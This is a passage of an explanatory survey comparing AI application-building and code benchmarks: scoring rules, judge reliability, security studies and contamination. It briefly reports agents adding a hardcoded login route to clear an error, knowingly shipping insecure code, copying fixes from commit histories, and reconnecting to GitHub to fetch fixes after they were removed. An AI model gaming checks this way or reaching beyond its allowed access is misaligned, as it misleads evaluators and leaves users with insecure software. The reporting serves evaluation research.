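GPT-5.2 passed about a quarter as many applications as the experts did, whichever model had built them, so it was strict but didn't favor its own. Gemini 3 Pro passed slightly more of its own applications and GPT-5.2's than the experts did. Only GLM-4.7 may have favored its own applications. It scored them three points behind Gemini's, while the experts scored them eight points behind. With 200 applications per model, this difference could be due to chance.

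All five judges ranked the three models in the same order as the experts, even though the judges' pass rates were very different. But the models were far apart in quality, and a small self-preference could still change the order of two nearly equal models.

### Replacing the judge, repeating the scoring and requiring evidence

The most direct check for self-preference is to have a model from another company score the same applications. WebCraftBench did this and the ranking hardly changed, but both judges relied on the same exploration of the applications. Two judges can also share a bias, such as a preference for long code, so a sample of human verdicts is still necessary.

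Repeated scoring shows how much of a result is due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues ran their judge five times on the same applications, it gave the same verdict every time for about 96% of them. Tran and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fixed applications and also had models build the applications again. Differences between the newly built applications accounted for 73.5% to 92.5% of the variation. On a limited budget, generating each application several times would therefore be more useful than judging one version repeatedly.

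Running an automated judge several times can't correct a systematic error. A judge that fails every application is perfectly consistent, and one that always overlooks a certain kind of fault will make the same mistake on every run.

Requiring judges to record evidence prevents some of these errors. A judge that must record that the right items appeared before it passes the filter can't assume from the code that the filter works. It should also have to show that it tried a feature before failing it. The judge can still misread the evidence, as Cookie's judge did with the platform game.

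## Benchmarks for complete applications with accounts and databases

Many people who ask for an application need it to store data, identify its users and perhaps charge them. A to-do list in a single HTML file serves one person in one browser. If its items disappear when the user closes the tab, a test that never reloads the page won't detect the loss.

Suppose the request is for a to-do list that Anna and Ben can each use on a phone and a laptop. The items must be stored in a database on a server, and the page must send every change to the server. The server must check who is asking (authentication) and which items that person may see or change (authorization).

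If the list has a paid version, Anna pays on a page run by a payment company such as Stripe. The company then reports the payment to the server in a separate message, which may arrive after Anna has returned to her list. If the server fails to match the message to her account, she still has the free version after paying.

### How Vibe Code Bench works

Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI agent instead of writing the code. Vibe Code Bench tests whether AI agents can build complete web applications this way. It has 100 specifications with 964 workflows that contain 10,131 steps in total. One workflow for a social network is to create an account, write a post, comment on it and sign out. For this benchmark, Tran and colleagues compared automated evaluators with people.

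Of the 100 applications, 24 are for personal use, such as a habit tracker, and 45 are products that might support a business, such as a service for reserving parking spaces. The other 31 are internal company tools, which often give different users different rights. Twenty-eight applications require payments, email or both. GPT-5 drafted the specifications and workflows, and two product managers edited them and checked that each tested feature was in the specification or clearly followed from it.

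In *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, Krishnan (2025) says that Vals AI chose plain-language workflows over unit tests to keep the requests realistic. But the benchmark prescribes the technology, because applications built with freely chosen technologies varied too much to evaluate at scale.

Each application goes through five stages:

1. The model receives the specification in an isolated environment with a terminal and a browser. It can use Supabase, which provides a database, logins and file storage, and a version of Stripe in which no real money moves. MailHog, a test mail server, catches outgoing email.
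2. The model has up to five hours to build the application with React, the build tool Vite, the styling library Tailwind, and Supabase.
3. It submits the code with a file for Docker, a system for packaging programs so that they run the same way on different machines. If the application doesn't start, all its workflows fail.
4. A browser agent carries out each workflow in a fresh browser session and marks every step as passed or failed. It can take up to 100 actions per workflow.
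5. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average over the 50 applications in the test set.

The five-hour limit also caused some failures. Krishnan reports that models were still adding features when time ran out and had no application that would start. The benchmark now warns them 30 minutes before the end. Testing one application costs $10 to $20, often more than building it.

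### What the 90% rule does to a score

Suppose a workflow has ten steps, and each succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. It passes if all ten succeed or exactly one fails:

$$P(\text{pass}) = p^{10} + 10\,p^9(1-p)$$

The last column of the table shows the result if every step had to succeed.

| Success per step | Workflow passes under the 90% rule | Workflow passes if every step must succeed |
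|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.6% | 90.4% |
| 95% | 91.4% | 59.9% |
| 85% | 54.4% | 19.7% |

If each step's chance of passing falls from 95% to 85%, the workflow's chance of passing falls by 37 percentage points. In practice the steps are not independent, because a user who can't sign up can't do anything else.

The rule is also stricter on short workflows. A nine-step workflow fails if one step fails, because completing 89% of the steps is not enough, but a ten-step workflow can pass with one failed step. If each step had a 95% chance of success, the nine-step workflow would pass 63% of the time and the ten-step workflow 91%.

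Krishnan says that Vals AI chose 90% because human testers agreed with one another at about that rate. This is a reasonable allowance for testing errors, but the rule also allows real faults, whichever step they affect. A ten-step workflow for buying the paid to-do list could pass even if it failed the last step, which checks that the paid features are available.

### Results in March 2026

Tran and colleagues tested 16 models. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest score, 61.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.6%. Scores were much lower when an application needed both payments and email:

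| Model | All 50 applications | No payments or email (37) | Both payments and email (7) | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% | 71.3% | 29.6% | $11.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.6% | 63.6% | 41.6% | $8.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0% | 38.4% | 3.6% | $3.83 |
| GLM-5 | 23.4% | 27.6% | 7.7% | $40.27 |
| Average of 16 models | 29.5% | 34.2% | 13.5% | – |

The services may not account for the whole drop, since seven applications are a small sample and may also be more complex in other ways. Average scores were also lower for business ideas (29.9%) and company tools (18.6%) than for personal applications (43.0%).

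Only 8.8% of the applications built by the five best models passed every workflow, and 12.8% passed none. Of those built by the five weakest models, 73.2% passed none, and 14.0% didn't start. Better models scored higher mainly because fewer of their applications failed completely.

Tran and colleagues also sorted the failed workflows of applications that had started by type of failure. In 46.7% of them, a feature from the specification was missing. Another 20.4% failed because of problems with accounts, such as a login that didn't work or a user who couldn't get the right role. In 14.8%, the application blocked something it should have allowed. Wrong data or faulty server logic caused only 1.9%, though a browser agent can detect such faults only when they show on the page. The percentages combine all 16 models, and weak models fail more workflows, so the breakdown probably reflects the failures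 of weak models more than those of the best ones.

The most common cause of wrongly blocked actions was row-level security, the database rules that determine which records each user may read or change. If the rules on the shared to-do list are too strict, Anna can't save her own items and the workflow fails. But every workflow in which Anna uses her own list still passes when the rules are loose enough to let Ben read her items.

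### Do models that test their work do better?

Models that used the browser more while building, mainly to try out their own applications, tended to score higher. The correlation between browser calls per application and score was 0.72, and it stayed the same after Tran and colleagues controlled for building time. The number of file edits barely correlated with score (0.09).

Testing may well help, but a stronger model could also be both better at building and more inclined to test, without one causing the other. The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.90, because it is based on only 16 models. Tran and colleagues attribute the gap between GPT-5.2 (53.5%) and GPT-5.2-Codex (37.9%) to self-testing. GPT-5.2 made almost three times as many browser calls, but the two models also differ in their training.

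A better test would vary how much one model checks its work and keep everything else the same. The closest experiment tested models on 20 applications with their ability to see images switched off. This lowered the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro but made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6's, so the benefit of seeing the page seems to vary by model.

### Newer models and teams of agents

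The March scores are out of date. On 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard kept by Tran and colleagues with 93.77%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 92.39%. GPT-5.3-Codex was 63rd, still with 61.77%. The best score rose by 32 points in about eight months on the same version of the benchmark, 1.1.

Good results had also become much cheaper. Meta's Muse Ember scored 83.70% for about five cents per application, while Claude Fable 5.2 cost $22.13. The top nine entries were within five points of one another, which suggests that version 1.1 was close to saturation.

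Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams in which a lead agent gives parts of the work to others. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. The study tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort, and found a statistically significant difference in score only for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Giving a single agent more reasoning effort may be a better use of the money.

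### ViBench and building on earlier code

Vibe Code Bench ends when the model submits its first version, but most people go on to ask for changes. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) tests both the first version and later changes. Its tasks come from records of 15 applications that people built on Replit, a commercial platform for vibe coding. The requirements describe only what a user should be able to do and, unlike those of Vibe Code Bench, don't prescribe any technology.

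Vaezipoor's *Vibe Check* gives a booking system for a barber shop and the party game Mafia as examples of applications. People wrote test plans for each application, such as playing a round of Mafia to see whether the rules work. An automated evaluator carries out the plans by writing and running short pieces of browser code, using the results to decide what to do next. The evaluator agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 steps.

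The benchmark has three kinds of task. ZenML's *LLMOps database* describes the two in which the model adds a feature to an existing application:

- In the first kind of task, the model builds an application from nothing.
- In "Vibe-to-ref", it extends a reference implementation, which is known to work.
- In "Vibe-on-Vibe", it extends an application that it built earlier itself.

ViBench's main measure, Pass@1, is the share of results that are fully correct on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 46% and GPT-5.2 reached 42%, while no model with downloadable weights exceeded 12%. Some of those models failed completely on up to 40% of their applications.

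Extending the reference implementation was easier than building from nothing. Vaezipoor had considered extensions inherently harder because the agent must first understand someone else's code. Building from nothing may have been harder partly because a complete application has more features, and under Pass@1 a fault in any of them counts as a failure.

Seven of the nine models did worse when extending their own code than when extending the reference. The most direct explanation is that the new feature depends on something the model got wrong earlier. If Anna's items never reach the database, for example, a feature for sharing them with Ben can't work either. Vibe-on-Vibe scores therefore partly measure the quality of the first version again, but they also reflect real use, because users have to continue with whatever the model built.

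Results from EvoCode-Bench, which tests coding agents over successive rounds of requests, show a similar pattern. Schmid reports in *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 78.9% of single rounds that started from clean code but only 44.0% when it had to build on its own work. Across all models, more than 57% of the failures in long sessions came in rounds that models could easily solve from a clean start. Many of these failures must therefore be due to the earlier code rather than the difficulty of the request.

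ViBench scores have also risen quickly. Vaezipoor reports that by May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 87.8% and GPT-5.5 had one of 86.5% when building 24 applications from scratch. The rise from 46% probably overstates the improvement, because this test leaves out extensions. The leaderboard may also count parts of applications or repeated runs, since neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of applications out of 24.

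Vaezipoor works for Georgian, an investment firm that led a $400 million funding round for Replit in March 2026. Replit runs ViBench about ten times a week to check its own product. Neither company has a model in the ranking, but both benefit if the industry adopts the benchmark.

### Applications that pass and are not secure

Tran and colleagues state that their functional tests did not measure visual design, code quality or security. Krishnan noticed that applications by the Chinese models Qwen and GLM were mostly unstyled, even when they scored about as well as others. Users can see poor styling, but they are unlikely to notice a security flaw such as a database that strangers can read.

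Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found a login that accepted any password. The coding agent had left a note in the code to add the password check later but never added it. A browser agent that signed in with the correct email and password would have marked the step as passed.

Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications built with Claude Code or Lovable, in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They randomly chose 200 web applications that were live on the internet. Two coding agents, each with two sets of security instructions, examined every application. Removing duplicates left 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent tried to confirm these with harmless attacks, and two researchers reviewed what was left and accepted 1,186.

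Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median among those was six. Deng and colleagues rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities as high or critical. The three most common types were:

- Broken access control, where users can reach data or functions that should be closed to them, affected 64.0% of the applications.
- Injection, where the application runs text from a user as code or as a database command, affected 54.0%.
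- Authentication failures, such as the missing password check, affected 51.5%.

One of the applications was a healthcare platform that exposed a large amount of customer information.

The study did not examine human-written applications in the same way, so the 91.0% is not evidence that AI-built applications are less secure than others. The sample also includes only applications with public source code. Still, the researchers confirmed the vulnerabilities on live sites, and many of the faults were serious.

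Of the vulnerabilities, 55.5% broke a security rule that the user had not mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server. Vibe Code Bench doesn't test most such rules, because it tests only what is in the specification or clearly follows from it. Another 8.4% arose when an agent weakened a protection to get rid of a visible error. In one case, a login through Supabase kept failing, so the agent added a second login route with a fixed username and password. A fix like this could raise the score on a functional benchmark.

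To find out what prevents vulnerabilities, Deng and colleagues took 70 of them and restored each application to its state before the vulnerability appeared. They then asked an agent for the same feature three times under each of eight conditions. The table shows how often the same or a similar vulnerability came back under six of those conditions.

| Condition | Vulnerability came back |
|---|---|
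| Baseline: GPT-5.6 Terra with a short request | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Harness includes security instructions | 11.9% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

Adding a few words about production to the request improved the result more than using a stronger model did. Detailed technical instructions made the result much worse, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less judgment. This is a problem for benchmarks that make their requests more precise to simplify scoring.

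The results for the three models also show that functional scores predict security poorly. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 77.1% on version 1.1 of Vibe Code Bench and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 74.6%, yet Luna reintroduced vulnerabilities far more often. Someone choosing between the two by these scores would have picked the less secure model, although the scores are close and the two studies used different tasks.

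In 90 of the 434 runs in which a vulnerability came back, the agent had explicitly recognized the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment.

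## How results compare with those of code-generation benchmarks

The table compares three code benchmarks with two application benchmarks. The repeatability row refers to scoring the same output more than once. If a model attempts the task again, the result can differ on any of the five.

| | HumanEval (function) | LiveCodeBench (contest) | SWE-bench Verified (repository) | MiniAppBench (mini-application) | Vibe Code Bench (complete application) |
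|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A function's name, inputs and description | A contest problem | A reported issue and the full codebase | A self-contained request | A specification in plain language |
| Deliverable | One Python function | One program | A patch | One HTML file | A web application with a database |
| What decides correctness | Unit tests | Hidden tests | The project's own tests | A judge model that reads the code and uses the application | A browser agent that follows written workflows |
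| What the score counts | Problems solved | Problems solved, if newer than the model's training data | Issues fixed without breaking other tests | Applications whose lowest of three scores is at least 0.8 | Workflows with at least 90% of steps passed |
| Repeatability | Exact | Exact | Exact in a fixed environment | Same verdict in five runs for about 96% of applications | Standard error of 1 to 3 points over five runs on six applications |
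| Not measured | Large programs, interfaces | Existing code, interfaces | Building from nothing, most interface work | Accounts, databases, later changes | Design, code quality, security, later changes |

### Close on SWE-bench, far apart on applications

Tran and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with MiniMax M2.5, a model with downloadable weights. The two were 2.8 percentage points apart on SWE-bench but 42.7 points apart on Vibe Code Bench, where Claude scored 57.6% and MiniMax 14.9%. On ViBench, none of the models with downloadable weights scored above 12%. Zhong and colleagues note that some of these models are competitive on SWE-bench, and conclude that building applications takes abilities that current code benchmarks don't measure.

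Qwen3-Coder-480B, a programming model that Alibaba released in July 2025, shows the largest contrast between code-generation benchmarks and MiniAppBench. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Cutting-Edge AI Coding Model Qwen3-Coder* claimed the best SWE-bench Verified result of any open model. The cloud-computing company Nebius reported in *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* (2025) that the model solved 66.5% of 484 tasks from that benchmark. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) lists its scores as 86.7% on EvalPlus, which adds more tests to HumanEval and MBPP, and 44.9% on version 6 of LiveCodeBench. On MiniAppBench, it ranked fifteenth out of 16 models, passing 1.83% of all tasks and none of the medium or hard ones.

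Models can also rank differently on the two kinds of benchmark. When Nebius tested models on SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 100 steps, Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 64.7% and GLM-4.5-Air scored 58.2%. On MiniAppBench, GLM-4.5-Air passed 7.09% of the tasks, almost four times as many as Qwen3-Coder, although the model versions may differ between the two tests.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had earlier raised similar doubts about code benchmarks. It describes a code-editor extension that offered programmers two completions from different models and recorded which one they chose. After more than 11,000 votes on ten models, the researchers found that existing benchmarks did not necessarily correlate well with programmers' choices. Smaller models tended to do better on code that resembled benchmark problems. The votes were about snippets inside an editor, so they provide little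 evidence about applications.

### Other explanations for the gaps

These gaps could mean that building applications is a separate ability, but saturation, strict thresholds, the generation harness or training aimed at the older test could each produce them too.

Saturation hides differences between models. Three Qwen models scored within 2.4 points of each other on EvalPlus (86.6% to 89.0%) but were spread over 14 points on LiveCodeBench (44.9% to 58.9%). Both are code benchmarks, so a narrow gap on a code benchmark and a wide gap on an application benchmark does not by itself show that building applications is a separate ability.

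SWE-bench Verified has a similar problem. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 entries, dating from 2023 to 2025, on its official leaderboard as of 30 July 2026. The top two each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, which leaves only 164 tasks that could separate them.

To compare two entries, Liu and colleagues look only at tasks that one entry solved and the other didn't. If the first entry alone solved $b$ tasks and the second alone solved $c$, the difference is statistically significant roughly when

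$$|b-c| \ge 1.96\sqrt{b+c}$$

Neighboring entries in the top 30 typically had different results on 61 tasks, so one would have to lead the other by about 15 tasks, or 3 points, for the difference to be statistically significant. The typical lead was one task, and none of the 29 neighboring pairs differed significantly.

The 2.8-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 on SWE-bench would be 14 of 500 tasks. If the two models had different results on about 61 tasks, that gap could be due to chance. Their gap on Vibe Code Bench is about eight times its standard error, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. SWE-bench may have failed to detect a real difference in how well the two models fix bugs.

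Strict thresholds can widen gaps between models' scores. Under Vibe Code Bench's 90% rule, a model that makes somewhat more small mistakes than another can score far lower.

The harness may also have put some models at a disadvantage. On Vibe Code Bench, Claude could see the pages it was building, but MiniMax M2.5 had no usable browser vision. On MiniAppBench, a model has to write the whole application in one reply, whereas Nebius let Qwen3-Coder-480B take up to 500 steps per issue, during which it could run code and correct its mistakes.

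Qwen3-Coder-480B's replies on MiniAppBench averaged 2,325 tokens, the shortest of any model tested, compared with 13,153 for Claude Opus 4.5. Across the 16 models, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between token use and pass rate. Qwen3-Coder's very low score could partly reflect short programs written in a single attempt, though longer replies may not cause better results. Letting the model revise its application would help test this explanation.

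The harness has a large effect on SWE-bench scores too. Liu and colleagues found nine harnesses that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they solved between 168 and 317 tasks. That is a difference of 29.8 percentage points with the same model, while the top 30 were all within 8.8 points of each other. Different teams built the harnesses at different times, so some of the difference may reflect how much work each team put in.

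Finally, developers can train a model for the older test. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven models that other developers had trained on records of agents resolving software issues, which had raised their SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 points. The tests used LiveCodeBench and three kinds of task from Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

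In 18 of the 28 comparisons, the trained model did worse than its base model. OpenHands LM 32B, for example, scored 37.2% on SWE-bench Verified, up from its base model's 7.0%, but its success rate at repairing a damaged Django method was 13.9%, down from 47.4%. Part of that drop came from replies that did not follow the instructions.

Many of the other changes were small enough to be due to chance, and none of the tasks involved building an application. The extra training may mainly have taught the models to work in an agent harness, which the four other tests did not use. Still, a model with this kind of training could score well on SWE-bench and poorly on applications because its SWE-bench score overstates its general programming ability.

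### Four models on both kinds of benchmark

Four of the models in MiniAppBench's first results also appear in the Qwen Team's tests, which ran every model through the same harnesses. The tests include SWE-bench Pro, which succeeds SWE-bench Verified and has longer tasks. SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent are two harnesses for fixing issues.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench Pro, SWE-agent | MiniAppBench |
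|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 51.6% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 50.5% | 26.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 45.1% | 18.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 40.8% | 17.1% |
| Range (points) | 4.0 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 24.0 |

The four models rank in the same order on SWE-bench Pro and MiniAppBench. The order is also the same on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, except that the last two models, which are 0.6 points apart, are swapped. The order changes more between the two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks second with one and last with the other. The similar rankings suggest that MiniAppBench mostly magnifies differences that also appear on code benchmarks. With only four models, though, two random orders would match one time in 24.

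Scores close to 100% leave less room for gaps between models, so it helps to compare odds, which are passes divided by failures. Claude Opus 4.5's odds are 1.2 times MiniMax-M2.1's on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, 1.5 times on SWE-bench Pro and 3.4 times on MiniAppBench. The gap is still much wider on MiniAppBench, so closeness to 100% explains only part of the difference between benchmarks. Thresholds, the use of a single reply or a real difference in ability could explain the rest.

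### What a proper test would need

A proper test would run many models through the same harness on both kinds of benchmark and publish the correlation with a confidence interval. For a correlation $r$ across $n$ models, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With ten models, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.92, so the true correlation could be close to zero or very strong. With 50 models, the interval narrows to between 0.52 and 0.82.

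Zhuo and colleagues published the closest comparison, between the model ranking on their voting site, BigCodeArena, and the ranking on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python tasks. The rank correlation was 0.43, with a confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.8 if all ten models were in both rankings. BigCodeArena's correlation with WebDev Arena was only slightly higher at 0.50, or 0.68 for BigCodeArena's web requests alone. These figures are too imprecise to show that votes on applications agree better with one another than with a code benchmark. BigCodeArena's votes also cover much more than applications.

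Random error also lowers correlations. If a benchmark's reliability is $\rho$, where 1 means no random error, its expected correlation with a perfect measure of the same ability is $\sqrt{\rho}$. Liu and colleagues calculated a reliability of 0.994 for SWE-bench Verified across all 134 entries but only 0.475 across the top ten. Since $\sqrt{0.475}$ is about 0.69, an application benchmark that measured exactly the same ability would have an expected correlation of at most about 0.69 with SWE-bench Verified among those ten. A low correlation among leading models is therefore weak evidence that the two benchmarks measure different abilities.

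Including weak models would solve this problem, but strong models beat weak ones at almost everything, so application benchmarks would probably correlate with code benchmarks even if building applications took some extra skill. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed ten standard benchmarks across 156 models and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. A good study would report the correlation across all models and within groups of similar strength.

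Scores on different code benchmarks don't always correlate with one another either. *APTBench* (2025) compared five general benchmarks, including EvalPlus, with agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, and found that most of the correlations were weak and negative. If solving short programming problems and repairing a codebase are partly different skills, a weak correlation between one code benchmark and one application benchmark would not show that building applications is distinct from programming in general.

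Current evidence suggests that application benchmarks reveal differences between models that SWE-bench Verified no longer shows. Researchers do not yet know whether those differences come from a separate ability.

### Defects and contamination in the code benchmarks

The comparison also depends on how reliable the code-generation scores are. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that the best SWE-bench Verified score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It also audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

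Some tests checked for fixes that the task description didn't mention. One task described a single fault in a function of the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

Tests can also be too weak. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests and ranked 30 agents again. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.79, so some agents had earned their original places with fixes that the stronger tests rejected.

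Contamination is also a problem, because the issues and their solutions are public. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the name from Django's release notes.

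Scores on new tasks are much lower. Nebius also tested models on 49 issues collected after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 35.5% of them, compared with 66.5% on older ones. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the new issues may be harder and 49 is a small sample.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice later in 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but an audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated pipeline with a final human check identified 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers identified 249. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

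If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, which could account for most of the 10.3 percentage points above 70%.

Another possible reason is copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The Qwen Team saw similar behavior while training a model to fix issues. After it removed the later commits from the local copy, the model learned to reconnect to GitHub and download the fix. The team then blocked commands that combined a link to the project with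 a download tool.

LiveCodeBench's protection against contamination depends on adding new problems. The newest problems in version 6 date from spring 2025, but the training data for the Qwen Team's Qwen3-Coder-Next runs to the end of September 2025, so release dates no longer rule out that this data included the problems and their solutions. The same applies to any later model unless its developer removes them from the training data.

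Contamination could also help explain why models' scores are close on SWE-bench and far apart on application benchmarks. A weaker model that was trained on the fixes for public issues can score as well as a stronger one on those issues, but this doesn't help it on an application benchmark whose tests are private.

### What code benchmarks do better

Code benchmarks still have advantages over application benchmarks. A program that passes its tests will pass them again in the same environment, and no judge model has to interpret a screenshot. When a test is wrong, anyone can read it and show why. The SWE-bench leaderboard also publishes each entry's result on every task, which let Liu and colleagues compare entries without running any models.

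Scoring a code benchmark also takes only the computing time to run each project's tests, with no calls to a language model, whereas Vibe Code Bench needs a browser agent for every workflow. This makes it practical for a developer to run a code benchmark after every small change to a model, with several attempts per task.

SWE-bench and its successors also cover the maintenance of large codebases that other people wrote, which most application benchmarks leave out. FronTalk, Web-Bench and ViBench do test changes to existing code, but that code is usually a small application or the model's own earlier work. SWE-bench Multilingual extends bug fixing to several programming languages, while the application benchmarks mostly use JavaScript and its frameworks. A team that maintains an old Java system would learn more from results on a carefully checked set of real issues than from any score for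 building applications from scratch.

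## Why scores from different application benchmarks are hard to compare

GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are practically tied on MiniAppBench, with 309 and 308 passes out of 500 (61.80% and 61.60%) in the official results table from Zhang and colleagues. On Vibe Code Bench, however, Tran and colleagues measured 23.36% for GLM-5 and 57.57% for Claude. That 34-point gap is almost six times its standard error, so it isn't due to chance.

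GPT-5.3-Codex moves in the opposite direction. The table lists the six models that appear in both sets of results and their ranks among the six.

| Model | MiniAppBench | Vibe Code Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 61.80% (1st) | 23.36% (4th) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.60% (2nd) | 57.57% (2nd) |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.46% (3rd) | 53.50% (3rd) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 36.20% (4th) | 61.77% (1st) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.62% (5th) | 20.20% (5th) |
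| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.77% (6th) | 1.20% (6th) |

The rank correlation is 0.49, and it would be lower if the same two models didn't come last on both. Among the top four models it is −0.8, though four is far too few to establish a pattern.

We can't use a general test to decide which result to believe. According to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, GLM-5 scored 50 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53 on an index that averages ten evaluations. That is close to the MiniAppBench result, but the index doesn't test whether a model can build an application.

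### What could explain the gap

The two benchmarks differ in almost every respect:

| | MiniAppBench | Vibe Code Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A simulation, game or small tool, but no plain record-keeping | A complete application, usually with accounts and stored data |
| Deliverable | One HTML file | A React project with a database |
| Building | One reply, within 15 minutes | Up to five hours with a terminal, a browser and database tools |
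| Judge | Gemini 3 Pro, without screenshots | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with screenshots |
| Score | Share of applications whose lowest score is at least 0.8 | Average share of workflows passed |
| Sample | 500 tasks | 50 applications with 473 workflows |

The best clue comes from the results that Tran and colleagues give for each type of application:

| Type of application | Number | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gap (points) |
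|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal use | 12 | 44.2% | 56.6% | 12.4 |
| Business ideas | 22 | 21.6% | 63.1% | 41.5 |
| Company tools | 16 | 10.1% | 50.7% | 40.6 |

Most of the personal applications need no login, so they are the most similar to mini-applications. Their gap is less than a third the size of the others', and with only 12 applications it could be due to chance. Accounts and user roles may therefore explain much of GLM-5's low score. Payments and email don't, because the gap was just as wide (36 points) on the applications that need neither.

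The mix of tasks also affects GPT-5.3-Codex's score. On MiniAppBench, it was 9 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 in the tools category but 36 points behind in science, which makes up 37% of the tasks. It would have scored much better on a benchmark with more tools and less science.

The long building sessions may have hurt GLM-5 too. It averaged 224 minutes per application, compared with 21 for Claude, so many of its runs probably came close to the five-hour limit. It also cost almost five times as much per application, which suggests it was doing a lot of extra work and not just waiting for a slow server.

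GLM-5 also had to build its pages without seeing them, because its provider's setup had no usable browser vision. This is unlikely to be the main reason for its lower score, because when Tran and colleagues switched off vision for three leading models, those models still did better than the models with downloadable weights.

The GLM models don't seem to be generally weak at working as agents. On Cookie-Bench, where models build React projects with tools, Yang and colleagues scored GLM-5.1, the successor to GLM-5, at 76.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.0. Cookie-Bench doesn't test databases or logins, so this result also suggests that databases and logins are the likely cause, although GLM-5.1 may simply be better than GLM-5.

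The judges differ as well, and changing the judge can move a pass rate by tens of points. Model settings also affect scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.50% on Vibe Code Bench with extended reasoning on, 4 points lower than with it off. To separate these causes, someone would have to change one thing at a time, for example by giving both models MiniAppBench's tasks in Vibe Code Bench's harness.

### One to-do list under six rules

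The scoring rule can change a result even when everything else stays the same. Suppose a to-do app has one fault: an item ticked in the Active view stays on the screen. One benchmark's judge gives the app 0.9 for intention, 0.9 for static quality and 0.7 for dynamic behavior. Another benchmark divides the app into four requirements with three checks each, and the fault makes one check fail. A third uses a ten-step workflow, and the fault makes one step fail.

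| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three scores, threshold 0.8 | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.83 | Pass |
| Lowest of the three scores, threshold 0.8 (MiniAppBench) | 0.7 | Fail |
| Share of checks passed | 11/12 | 92% |
| Share of requirements with all checks passed (WebRISE) | 3/4 | 75% |
| Every requirement must pass | 3 of 4 pass | Fail |
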